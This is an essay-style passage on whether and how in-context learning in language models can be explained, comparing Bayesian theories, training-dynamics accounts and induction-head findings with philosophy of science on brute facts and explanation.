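Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, address how models handle new tasks. They object that Xie and colleagues treat the training text as coming from an unstructured set of concepts, when language is built from parts that people constantly recombine. For example, a writer can use the relation between a country and its capital in a list, a story or a quiz. If a model has learned operations such as going from a country to its capital, it can do a new task in a prompt as long as the task is made of familiar operations.

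One account describes text by a grammar in which each document has a tree of operations, and measures a task's complexity by the number of nodes in the tree that expresses it. Suppose a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals. The simplest explanation is that the writer is repeating one operation, "give the capital", and an ideal predictor will favour it over more complex explanations. For example, the pairs could also be a random string of words, or the writer could be alternating between capitals and largest cities in countries where the two are the same.

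Hahn and Goyal prove that, as an ideal predictor works through a prompt with n examples, its total number of mistakes is on average at most of the order of

R_n + D,

where D is the complexity of the task and R_n measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation n times than to use it once. The idea behind the proof is that every mistake provides information about the task, so a simple task can cause only a limited number of them. If the limit were ten mistakes however long the prompt, the error rate would be at most 10% over 100 examples and 1% over 1,000.

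The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how easily the language expresses repetition. In the simplest grammars of this kind, R_n is infinite when there is more than one example, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Natural languages express repetition more easily because they have lists and constructions such as "Ann ordered soup, Bob fish and Carol rice", which apply one relation to several pairs.

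This account leads to testable predictions. Tasks with more complex descriptions should be harder to learn from a prompt, and models should do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Hahn and Goyal report both effects in small transformers trained on text with this structure and in large language models, though the large-model evidence on complexity comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The theory also implies that learning should get harder as the number of operations in the language grows, but not as the number of objects does. The small transformers behaved this way, but the prediction is hard to check in large models because nobody can count the operations in their training text.

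The small transformers combined skills that had never appeared together in training. This is the best evidence that in-context learning can go beyond the tasks in the training text. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it concerns a predictor with unlimited data and capacity. The bound also leaves out constants that could exceed the number of examples in a realistic prompt. Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that the bound may be uninformative when the number of objects, and hence the longest possible prompt, is small.

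For "ardengu", Xie and colleagues' theory requires the whole rule to be among the concepts in the training text, while Hahn and Goyal's requires only that the text contain operations such as moving a letter and adding an ending, and some way to apply them repeatedly.

### An account without a grammar

A more recent theory, Chiang and Yogatama's *Pelican Soup Framework* (2026), tries to rely on weaker assumptions about language. It criticises the hidden Markov assumption as too simple for natural language and avoids specifying a grammar. The title comes from a game in which players ask yes-or-no questions to recover a story that only the puzzle master knows. Once players have the story, they can answer any question about it, just as a model that has worked out the task can label any new input.

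They mainly assume that documents don't contradict themselves and that words can mean different things in different documents. "She" may refer to a homeowner in one story and a homeless person in another, but each story stays consistent. A prompt can likewise give a meaning to an arbitrary label. If the examples mark every favourable film review "foo" and every unfavourable one "bar", the model has to work out what "foo" means in that prompt.

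Let z* be the correct assignment of meanings to labels. Under some further conditions, Chiang and Yogatama show that the average log-probability of the right label over T examples is at least

(1/T) log p(z*).

If the assignment has a prior probability of 0.1, the model's typical probability for the right label (its geometric mean) is at least 0.79 over ten examples and 0.95 over 50. For an assignment with a prior of one in a million, the lower bounds are 0.25 and 0.76. Unusual tasks, such as labelling bad reviews "positive", should therefore need more examples than normal ones.

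Experiments with swapped labels support this only in part. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes tests in which the examples had the usual labels reversed. Large models could learn to reverse their answers, but small models kept to the usual meanings. A low prior explains why reversal is hard, but not why size makes such a difference, because the prior comes from the training text, and two models that had learned the same text perfectly would have the same prior.

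Chiang and Yogatama's theory also applies to a "perfect" model, meaning one that never breaks their assumptions. They admit it is trivial that such a model can follow instructions, since an answer that contradicted the instruction would break the assumption of consistency. It is harder to explain why real models come close. They leave the general question open but test one case with Calcutec, an artificial language with 100 basic symbols and rules such as "x44 and x67 imply x16". Each training document contains 16 chains of reasoning with some steps missing, and uses a few extra symbols whose meanings change from document to document. Transformers trained on these documents acquired in-context learning, so text with these properties can be enough to produce it, at least on a small scale.

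### Choosing between strategies

All these theories describe one ideal way to use a prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) starts from evidence that models learn different strategies under different conditions, and tries to predict which one a model will adopt. It treats training as a second, higher level of Bayesian inference, which weights strategies by how well they predict the data and how complex they are. Each strategy is itself a Bayesian way of answering prompts, and the model's behaviour is the average of the strategies under those weights.

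To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a general procedure has a complexity of 50 units and loses 1 unit of accuracy on each training example, while a lookup table of known tasks has a complexity of 500 units but loses only 0.9 per example. If we add complexity and lost accuracy together, the general procedure has the lower total after 1,000 examples (1,050 against 1,400), but the table has the lower total after 10,000 (9,500 against 10,050). The totals are equal at 4,500 examples, so a network that followed this trade-off would rely on the general procedure early in training and gradually change to the table.

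This framework predicts models' behaviour throughout training without access to their weights, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers can't explain a capability until they have looked inside the model. Its success still depends on some assumptions about how networks learn and on having the right strategies to compare. Researchers can list the strategies for a small artificial task, but nobody knows what they are for a large model trained on the internet.

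### How a capability develops

The accounts so far differ from mechanistic ones in several respects at once. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, classifies explanations along four axes: the level of organisation they describe, the mode of analysis, the period of time they cover, and how widely they generalise. It uses these axes to map current research on in-context learning and grokking. Under this scheme, a theory of an ideal predictor and a study of attention heads differ in both level and generality, so evidence for one is seldom evidence against the other.

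Stella Biderman and colleagues argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that researchers should study how models change during training. They say it is useful to ask why a finished model gave a certain output, but that a scientist should also ask why the model developed the behaviour. The answer can apply to every model that the same process produces.

One of their examples shows how studying only the finished network can be misleading. Some neurons in image classifiers respond only to pictures of one class. They looked like promising units for an explanation, but researchers found that they made the networks perform worse. Later work explained this by showing that the neurons were left over from an early stage of training, which nobody could have learned from the final network alone.

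Biderman and colleagues propose three signs of progress: researchers can predict a property before training finishes, then intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property they want. They don't treat these abilities as explanations in themselves, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve, or find a training recipe by trial and error, without knowing why either worked.

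Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can appear early in training and later disappear. A theory of the finished model alone could not explain why the ability was missing. The trade-off between strategies offers a reason, since a network may replace a general procedure with a lookup table once it has been trained on enough data to make the table worthwhile.

An explanation that appeals to training can also describe mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues accept that finding mechanisms helps explain a model's behavior, and object only that researchers usually look for them just in the finished model. In one study they praise, Chen and colleagues found that a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before its grammar improved. By changing when the representation appeared, they confirmed that it led to the improvement. They had to study both the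 network's training history and its internal workings to explain the change.

### Emergence as coarse-graining

Krakauer and colleagues offer a way to describe the inside of a network without listing its parts. The shorter description they require for emergence is coarse-grained, meaning it uses a few larger variables. These must "screen off" the details, so that once we know the variables, the details add nothing that matters for the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues cite everyday psychology as a successful theory of this kind. We often predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about their neurons.

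For in-context learning, the variable might be the task. Suppose two prompts use completely different word pairs to illustrate translation into French, and both put the model into the same internal state. If this state predicted the model's answer to any new word, we could ignore which examples had produced it. We would then have a short theory of the capability, however many attention heads the state was spread over.

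For language models, Krakauer and colleagues require evidence from inside the network because of how these models are trained. The molecules in a fluid are simple and nearly identical, so any complex pattern in the fluid must come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every weight separately to fit a huge body of text. Its abilities may have been put in piece by piece, like the functions of a calculator, with no simpler organisation behind them. We can't determine from outward behaviour whether such an organisation exists. Even a sudden improvement is weak evidence for one, since a program may fail every test until someone adds its last missing line.

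Krakauer and colleagues' discussion of OthelloGPT shows how demanding their standard for emergence is. Researchers trained this transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like a compact model of the game. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves, so they don't yet count OthelloGPT as a certain case of emergence.

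This position is closer to the mechanists' than it first seems. The explanation need not refer to attention heads or neurons, but its larger variables must still exist in the network and affect what the network does, much as Kaplan and Craver require. The two positions differ most if the full mechanism is too big for anyone to grasp. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found that they could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If that is generally true, a coarse-grained theory may be the only explanation that people can use.

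### One explanation, several algorithms

Mechanists object that theories of an ideal predictor are compatible with many internal procedures. A prompt might contain 20 film reviews, each labelled "foo" or "bar", followed by an unlabelled one. A network could keep a score for each possible task, such as judging sentiment or identifying the genre, and update the scores after every example. Or it could find the labelled review most similar to the new one and copy its label. Both procedures would improve with more examples and agree on most reviews, but they might disagree if the new film were unlike any in the prompt. If a theory predicts only the improvement, we can't use it to determine which procedure the network uses, or whether the network represents tasks at all.

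The objection is correct, and Marr's scheme implies it, since an answer at the computational level doesn't determine the algorithm. But this may be a strength for someone who wants to know why different kinds of networks can all learn from examples. Transformers and LSTMs process text in very different ways, yet both learned in context on GINC. An explanation that relied on attention heads would apply only to the transformers.

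A more serious worry is that Bayesian theories are too easy to fit. A defender can explain a model's success at a strange task by saying the task had a high enough prior, and its failure by saying the prior was too low. In GINC, researchers avoid this problem because they choose the concepts and their probabilities before training. Nobody can independently measure the concepts or their probabilities for a commercial language model, so the account is much harder to test on the systems people most want to understand.

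Mechanists' best evidence comes from cases where networks trained in the same way behave differently. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies in which networks that differed only in details such as their random starting weights developed different internal mechanisms, and then behaved differently in unusual cases. The training text and the task were the same for all these networks, so neither can explain why they differ. This evidence doesn't necessarily support explanation by individual neurons, however. In another study they describe, the broad mechanisms stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training, while the particular neurons involved kept changing.

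Mechanists are therefore wrong to say that a capability is wholly unexplained until someone knows its mechanism. Networks trained on a single GINC concept didn't learn in context because their training never required them to infer a concept, and this is a good explanation whatever algorithm they used. We have no comparable explanation of why the order of four examples changed a transformer's accuracy so much. An ideal predictor would probably be less sensitive to order, so the explanation likely depends on what the transformer does instead.

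## When a theory may leave something unexplained

The four positions differ partly on who has the burden of proof. Someone who treats in-context learning as basic may feel entitled to do so until someone else identifies a mechanism. A mechanist may reply that anyone who stops looking for a mechanism has to justify stopping.

How much evidence a person needs depends on what she claims. An engineer who builds on in-context learning without explaining it claims only that it works, which she can show. A researcher who says that particular attention heads produce it needs evidence about those heads. Someone who says that nothing explains it needs the most evidence, because she rules out every possible explanation, including ones nobody has thought of.

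Scientists have often declined to explain something, and some of them were right to. The engineer's colleagues may still think that researchers in her field should give them an explanation.

### Questions that scientists decline

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* (1980), he argues that explanation can't be a minimum requirement for a theory, like consistency. If it were, Newton would have had to explain gravity before he could publish his account of the planets. Instead, Newton wrote that he had not been able to discover gravity's cause, and that "to us it is enough, that gravity does really exist" and acts by the laws he gave. He also ignored Johannes Kepler's demand that any theory of the heavens explain why there are exactly six planets.

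Kepler's question was based on the mistaken belief that there are only six planets. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, shows how to deal with such questions. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and points out that a question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply. For example, "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" presupposes that you wore one of them. If you wore neither, the right response is to say so, which van Fraassen calls a corrective answer.

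In his theory, a why-question consists of a fact, some alternatives to it and a standard for what counts as a relevant reason. If we ask why a model wrote "chien" rather than "Hund", we want to know how it settled on French, but if the alternative is "chat", we want to know how it settled on dogs. Either way, we presuppose that the model wrote "chien" and not the alternative, and that there is some relevant reason for this. The question does not arise for people whose background knowledge implies that one of these presuppositions is false.

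According to Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, van Fraassen's theory is meant to solve two traditional problems, rejected questions and the asymmetry between the flagpole and its shadow. Van Fraassen addresses the second with a story in which a guest complains that a tower's shadow spoils tea on the terrace. His host says that he chose the tower's height to commemorate a queen, and that the length of the shadow follows from it. A maid says that the host killed a woman he loved where the tower stands, and built it tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, we can explain the tower's height by the shadow it had to cast. A mechanist would answer that the host's plan, not the shadow, explains the height. But the guest and the maid still want different things explained, and a professional prompt writer may also have no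 use for an answer that a neuroscientist would want.

The question "Why does addition switch on at a certain model size?" presupposes that something switches on, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued that for some tasks nothing does. "Why can a model pick up a new task when its weights stay the same?" is harder to reject. Nobody has found a false presupposition in it, and nothing known about neural networks implies that there is no relevant reason. We can leave this question unanswered, as Newton did with the cause of gravity, but we can't yet dismiss it as we dismiss Kepler's question.

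### Which behaviour counts as natural

Scientists sometimes dismiss a question because they have changed their minds about what is normal. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin uses the term "ideals of natural order" for the patterns that scientists treat as needing no explanation. Followers of Aristotle thought it normal for a cart to stop when the horse stops pulling, so they had to ask what keeps an arrow moving after it leaves the bow. Once physicists accepted Newton's view that a body normally keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed, they had to explain why the arrow slows and falls, but not why it keeps going. They stopped looking for something that pushes the arrow without having found one.

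Physicists had a good reason to stop asking why a body left alone keeps moving in a straight line, because taking this as natural let them explain so much else. If a planet would go straight when left alone, its curved path must be due to a force, and Newton could calculate how strong that force had to be. Someone might propose that in-context learning is natural for language models in the same way, so that only failures to learn from a prompt would need explaining. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues come close to this. But to do more than give the capability a new name, the proposal would have to help explain those failures, for instance by letting researchers derive why a model's accuracy can depend so much on the order of the examples.

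Michael Friedman's "Explanation and Scientific Understanding" (1974) gives a different test for when we may leave something unexplained. Friedman accepts that scientists always have to take some facts as ultimate, but he thinks we understand the world better when we need fewer of them. For example, physicists once had separate laws for how a gas's pressure depends on its volume and for how fast gases leak through small holes. Both laws follow, at least approximately, if gases consist of molecules that obey Newton's mechanics. Physicists still have to leave the mechanics unexplained, but they now have one unexplained theory instead of several unexplained laws.

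If Lu and colleagues are right that most supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, their finding adds to our understanding by Friedman's test, even if nobody can explain in-context learning itself. By the same test, accepting each of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue as a brute fact would be about the worst result possible. The test also gives people a reason to keep looking for a mechanism, since one that explained in-context learning might explain other things that models do.

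The test is hard to make exact because nobody has a good way to count facts. Two laws joined by "and" form a single sentence, but joining them explains nothing. Friedman tried to avoid this by counting only laws that people could accept independently, and Philip Kitcher argued in 1976 that the attempt fails. We can still recognise clear cases without an exact count. As Symons notes, people once thought electricity and magnetism were distinct kinds of thing, but physicists now treat both as aspects of one electromagnetic field.

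### Correlations without a common cause

Some philosophers think we need mechanisms for a more urgent reason, because without them we couldn't trust any pattern to continue. Van Fraassen (1982), in *The Charybdis of Realism*, sets out their argument before attacking it. He borrows an example from Bertrand Russell, in which a man falling from the Empire State Building says as he passes the twenty-seventh floor, "Well, so far so good." The man has an unbroken record of safety, just as we have an unbroken record of sunrises. Only what we know about the causes, they argue, justifies relying on one record and not the other.

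Van Fraassen replies with a case from quantum physics, where people can rely on a pattern they can't trace to a common cause. Two generals, far apart, want to attack at the same unpredictable moment. A physicist gives each general a receiver with three settings and builds a source that sends out pairs of particles, one to each receiver. If a particle gets through a barrier in the receiver, a bell rings. Whenever the generals choose the same setting, exactly one bell rings.

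The obvious explanation is that the two particles leave the source with matching instructions. Van Fraassen makes this idea precise by requiring three things:

- Once we know the instructions, learning what happened at one receiver tells us nothing more about the other.
- What happens at each receiver depends on its own setting, not on the distant one.
- The instructions don't depend on which settings the generals choose.

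Suppose both generals use the same setting. Given the instructions, let p be the chance that the left bell rings and q the chance that the right one does. The bells never both ring, so pq = 0. They are never both silent, so (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0. One chance is therefore 0 and the other is 1, so the instructions must fix every result in advance. Each particle carries a "ring" or "don't ring" instruction for each of the three settings, and its partner carries the opposite instruction.

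In any set of three such instructions, at least two must be the same. So if the generals choose two different settings at random, exactly one bell should ring at least a third of the time. But quantum mechanics predicts a smaller fraction for some arrangements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities*, when two detectors are set 120 degrees apart, each particle registers "up" half the time and both do so three-eighths of the time. Both must then also register "down" three-eighths of the time, so they give opposite results only a quarter of the time. Experiments of this kind agree with quantum mechanics, so no set of instructions that meets all three requirements can explain the correlation. Physicists still reasonably expect the correlation to continue, because they have good evidence for quantum mechanics.

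Arthur Fine's *Do Correlations Need to be Explained?* (1989) argues that we shouldn't find such correlations mysterious. Physicists who accept that a single particle's behaviour is random don't ask what keeps its long-run frequencies stable. Fine sees no reason to be more puzzled by a stable relation between two random sequences than by a stable frequency within one. He thinks the demand for a cause comes from an older physics, as did the demand for something to push the arrow. Van Fraassen makes the same comparison with the arrow. Kronz's *EPR: The Correlations are Still A Mystery* (1988) critically examines this comparison as one of three claims on which van Fraassen's view depends.

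Others still find the correlations puzzling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary telegraph key that presses itself at random, while the receiver at the other end copies every press. We would be astonished if this happened with the cable cut, even though nobody could use the device to send a message. John Bell wrote that "the scientific attitude is that correlations cry out for explanation". Fine could reply that the telegraph astonishes us only because we know how telegraphs work, and that we have no such knowledge of particles for the correlations to contradict.

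Chibeni (2008) makes a better objection in *Explanations in Microphysics*, which is that the experiments rule out local common causes but leave other explanations open. One is David Bohm's 1952 theory, in which distant particles influence each other. Many physicists dislike such theories, but that doesn't make them impossible, and some physicists continue to develop them.

Chibeni also answers van Fraassen's objection that the demand to explain every regularity would never end, because each explanation relies on further regularities. He says no scientific realist makes such a strong demand. Someone can have a good theory without being able to explain its starting points, and still hope that somebody will explain them later. This seems right, and it applies equally to a theory of prompting that starts from in-context learning.

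Not every pattern has a single explanation. Forster, in *Unification and Scientific Realism Revisited*, agrees with van Fraassen that there is no "categorical imperative" to explain things by common causes. In a well-known example by Elliott Sober, bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen for centuries, presumably for unrelated reasons. Two abilities that improve together as language models grow might also do so for unrelated reasons.

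In quantum physics, a theorem rules out a whole class of explanations, yet people still dispute whether physicists may refuse to look for other kinds. Defenders of brute facts about language models have no such theorem to support their view.

### Four facts that scientists took as basic

One appealing rule is that scientists may treat a phenomenon as basic until a rival account explains it. The four cases below show how this rule would have worked.

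| What people took as basic | When | What later explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies attract each other by an inverse-square law | 1687 to 1915 | General relativity |
| Parents pass on hereditary factors in regular proportions | 1866 to about 1915 | Genes on chromosomes |
| Heat doesn't flow by itself from cold things to hot ones | 1850 to the 1870s | The statistics of molecules |
| Chemical compounds have properties that their elements lack | 1843 to 1927 | Quantum mechanics |

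Gravity is the best case for the rule. Astronomers used Newton's law to predict orbits, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where calculations based on that law had placed an unseen planet. People who proposed mechanisms, such as streams of tiny particles that push bodies together, added little that anyone could use. But Newton did look for a cause. He wrote that he had been unable to discover one, and he later speculated that an ether might be responsible. In Einstein's general relativity, mass curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. The theory also accounts for a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that astronomers could not get from Newton's law, but it leaves its own equations unexplained.

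Gregor Mendel crossed peas and, in one experiment, counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones among their descendants, a ratio close to three to one. He explained such ratios by supposing that each plant has two factors for a trait and passes on one of them, but he could not say what the factors were. Few people paid attention until 1900. Over the next 15 years, Thomas Hunt Morgan and others showed that the factors lie on chromosomes, the threadlike structures that cells copy when they divide. This explained Mendel's ratios and also why his rule that plants inherit different traits independently often fails. Factors that lie close together on a chromosome usually stay together.

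Thermodynamics is less favourable to the rule. Engineers and physicists could use its laws without knowing what heat is. Van Fraassen lists the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, among the searches for explanation that proved fruitful even though thermodynamics had seemed entirely adequate. Ludwig Boltzmann argued that heat spreads out because molecules have vastly more arrangements in which it is spread out than concentrated. This turned a strict law into a statistical one, with small exceptions that physicists later confirmed by watching tiny particles jiggle in water.

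In 1845, John James Waterston sent the Royal Society a paper that contained much of the kinetic theory, a rival explanation of heat. A referee dismissed it as nonsense, and it stayed in the society's archive until Lord Rayleigh found it in 1891. People who followed the rule would have gone on treating heat as basic, because as far as they knew nobody had offered an alternative. Waiting for a rival explanation therefore works only if scientists are willing to consider the ones they receive.

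Chemistry offers an example of people going beyond the rule. Symons traces the idea that chemical laws are independent of physics to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Mill pointed out that mechanical forces add up, whereas the effects of combining chemicals do not. In the 1920s, Broad still thought the properties of compounds probably couldn't be deduced. Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for quantum systems in 1926, and a year later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. Symons quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's view that the main doctrines of Broad and his allies seem "kooky" on current evidence.

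Whether physicists have explained chemistry is still in dispute. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms in the same numbers, so a physicist who enters only those particles into Schrödinger's equation starts with the same expression for both. Yet their structures differ, and ethanol dissolves in water far more readily. Robin Hendry and others argue that the difference in structure must come from somewhere else, and conclude that chemistry doesn't reduce to quantum mechanics. This is a serious argument, but it gives Broad little support, because he defined an emergent property as one that nobody could deduce even if they knew how the parts were arranged. Chemists who know the arrangement can calculate a great deal about how each molecule will behave.

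Broad admitted that nothing could logically compel us to accept such differences as ultimate, and Alexander confessed to "a horror of notions which the mind takes for ultimate and undefinable". Despite this caution, both wrongly inferred from the fact that nobody had a derivation that none existed.

In the cases of gravity, heredity and heat, the explanation also corrected the description. Van Fraassen similarly says that people in science generally unify small theories mostly by correcting them, not just by adding them together. Accepting a phenomenon as basic can therefore mean missing corrections to its description. Mendel's ratios were sound, but until people knew about chromosomes they had no good way to tell which traits would break his rule. Someone who has only a curve of accuracy against the number of examples likewise has no good way to tell when the curve will fail to hold.

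### What hindsight leaves out

These four stories can't show that unexplained things usually turn out to have mechanisms, because they are famous partly for having been explained. In other cases, people looked for a particular kind of explanation that didn't exist. Kepler looked for a reason there were six planets. Aristotle's followers looked for whatever kept an arrow moving in flight. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades designing a mechanical ether to carry light waves, and most of them lost interest after Einstein showed in 1905 that they didn't need it.

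Neither list includes facts that are still unexplained, such as the mass of the electron. Some of these will presumably be explained and others won't, so nobody can calculate a success rate yet. The waiting times in the table are no more useful, because they range from about 25 years to more than two centuries and leave out every case still waiting for an explanation.

The histories do support the weaker conclusion that the lack of an explanation at some date is only weak evidence that no mechanism exists, particularly when a field is young. A person who looked at heredity in 1880 or gravity in 1800 would have seen a useful law with no accepted mechanism, and would have been wrong to conclude that there was none. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so people have had much less time to explain its capabilities than they had for anything in the table.

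Because the arithmetic of a language model is already known, nobody can suppose that a new law takes effect in it, as Broad could suppose about combining atoms in the chemistry of his time. The problem is more like that of a physicist who already accepts molecules and wants to know whether a simpler account covers billions of them.

### Using a fact without giving up on it

The rule "basic until a rival appears" may mean that people can use in-context learning in their theories before anyone has explained it, which is harmless and probably unavoidable. It may also mean that nobody needs to look for an explanation until one turns up. If everyone followed that advice, an explanation would appear only by accident, and until then the capability would be treated as basic even if it had a mechanism.

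A little arithmetic shows why searching matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we think it equally likely that a capability has an intelligible mechanism and that it doesn't. Suppose also that a thorough search would find the mechanism 80% of the time if there were one. If the search fails, the probability that a mechanism exists falls from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

If nobody looks for a mechanism, nobody will find one, and a 0.5 probability that one exists stays at 0.5 however many years pass. People who say "nobody has found a mechanism" should therefore also say how hard anyone has looked, and whether they looked for the right kind of mechanism. A failed search for a single attention head that produces the whole capability would be little evidence against an explanation that involves hundreds of heads.

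Van Fraassen also recommends looking for explanations, although he thinks that explanation matters to us without being a separate aim of science. Some philosophers had argued that only realists, who believe that science describes hidden causes, have a reason to keep searching once a theory fits the data. Van Fraassen answers that the search mostly leads to theories that are simpler and more likely to fit new observations, and empiricists want those too.

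Not everyone has to search for a mechanism. An engineer can build on in-context learning while other people study attention heads, just as most breeders could leave chromosomes to Morgan. But calling a capability basic becomes a problem when people use it as a reason to discourage that work. A journal that rejected every paper on a capability's mechanism because it considered the capability basic would help create the lack of published explanations that it took as evidence for that view.

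### Putting numbers on the comparison

Suppose someone searches for a mechanism and proposes that a few particular attention heads let a model use the examples in its prompt. She tests this by ablation, removing or overwriting those heads to see which behaviour changes. We can use invented numbers to see how much the result should persuade us.

Before the experiment, we give her proposal a probability of 0.2. If it is true, there is a 60% chance that ablating the heads will remove most of the benefit of the examples while leaving the model's ordinary predictions nearly intact. (The chance is below 100% because other heads may take over the work.) On the brute-fact view, we suppose, the chance of that result is only 5%. If she gets the result, the probability of her proposal becomes

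(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

Her proposal, which we thought unlikely, is now three times as probable as its rival. If the ablation has no such effect, the probability of her proposal falls to 0.08 / 0.84, or about 0.10, so the experiment could also count against it.

The 5% is the weak point in this calculation. Someone who says that in-context learning has no deeper explanation hasn't predicted what will happen when a researcher disables a few attention heads. They could claim afterward to have expected any result, but the comparison depends heavily on what they would have predicted beforehand.

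| Chance of the result on the brute-fact view | Probability of the proposed mechanism after the result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.20 |

In the last row, the experiment doesn't favor either view, because both sides gave its result the same probability. A defender of brute facts can always protect his view by giving each result the same probability as the mechanist does, but then no ablation could support his view either.

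We might measure the figure by ablating many randomly chosen groups of heads of the same size. If five groups in a hundred had the same effect, 5% would be a fair estimate of how often it happens by chance. But this is the probability of the result if the proposed heads are nothing special, which could be true in many ways without in-context learning being brute. Some other group of heads might produce it, for example. The 0.8 that we gave to the brute-fact view should include all these other mechanisms, so if the ablation fails, much of the probability that her proposal loses should go to them.

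To enter the comparison properly, a defender of the view that the capability is brute has to make a more specific claim. He might say that in-context learning depends on the whole network so diffusely that no small group of heads matters more than any other. That would justify a figure like 5%, and an ablation could count against the claim. But it is a claim about how the network is organised, and someone could accept it and still believe that this organisation has an explanation. Neither confirming nor refuting it would therefore settle whether the capability is brute.

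Mechanists face the same difficulty when they claim only that some mechanism exists. Van Fraassen mentions a tenet of modern philosophy, perhaps owed to Kant, that a causal story can be fitted to any phenomenon and that only specific causal hypotheses have testable consequences. Bell showed that a whole class of causal explanations can also be tested if it is defined exactly enough, as in the case of the two generals. But "there is a mechanism somewhere in the network" is neither specific nor exactly defined, and it gives no more guidance about which heads to ablate than "there is no explanation" does. The experiment is useful to mechanists only if they name the heads and say what those heads do.

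## What has been found inside models that learn in context

By 2022, researchers at Anthropic had identified the attention heads they thought were responsible for in-context learning and described what those heads do. Other researchers have since proposed that different parts of the model are responsible, so there are now specific alternatives to the view that the capability is basic.

All the proposals depend on how an attention head works. From the list of numbers at each position in the text, a head computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, position *j* gets the weight

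w_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i),

where q · k_j is large when the query and the key match. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the total to update the current position. The weights always add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing.

### Finding an earlier match

Suppose the text so far is "blue moon rose blue". An induction head makes "moon" a likely next word, with help from a head in an earlier layer:

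1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token just before and records what it was. The position of "moon" now carries the information "preceded by *blue*", and the position of "rose" carries "preceded by *moon*".
2. At the final "blue", the induction head's query matches any key that contains "preceded by *blue*". Only the position of "moon" has one, so it gets most of the weight.
3. The value at that position identifies the token "moon", and the head's output makes "moon" more probable.

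The induction head relies on what the earlier head wrote, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights, and saved copies of each one during training. To measure in-context learning, they compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the advantage at the later token jumped from under 0.15 nats (units of log-probability) to about 0.4, which makes the right token typically about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with one layer never formed them and never gained much of this advantage.

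Some predictions got worse during the change, as one would expect if the models had begun to copy. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. After induction heads formed, a model became worse at predicting "Potter", because it was now more likely to predict "Dursley" again.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear alongside it, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that a key could combine information from a token and the one before it, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models with this alteration acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads from the small models and found that, in those built only from attention heads, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

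"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of attention heads in its full-scale models. It therefore rates the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. It also describes a rival explanation, that the sudden change during training may mark the point at which a network learns to use heads in different layers together. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that nobody had identified.

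"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that some induction heads in a 13-billion-weight model did more than copy. One attended to the matching words when the model translated a sentence between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make it plausible that a head can match by meaning as well as by spelling, but they are too few to show how much of the model's ability comes from such heads.

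Later work supports the basic account of copying. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the ability to repeat a string appears abruptly in training, as attention heads learn to attend to the previous token and to copy. Larger models learn this sooner from the same kind of data.

Olsson and colleagues noticed a serious drawback in their own measure. After the sudden change, a tiny two-layer model and a model with 13 billion weights got nearly the same score. But Brown and colleagues found that larger models gain much more from examples in a prompt, so the score can't be measuring all of the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

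### A signal for the task

Copying also can't explain the translation prompt that begins "sea → mer" and ends "dog →". The answer, "chien", appears nowhere in the prompt.

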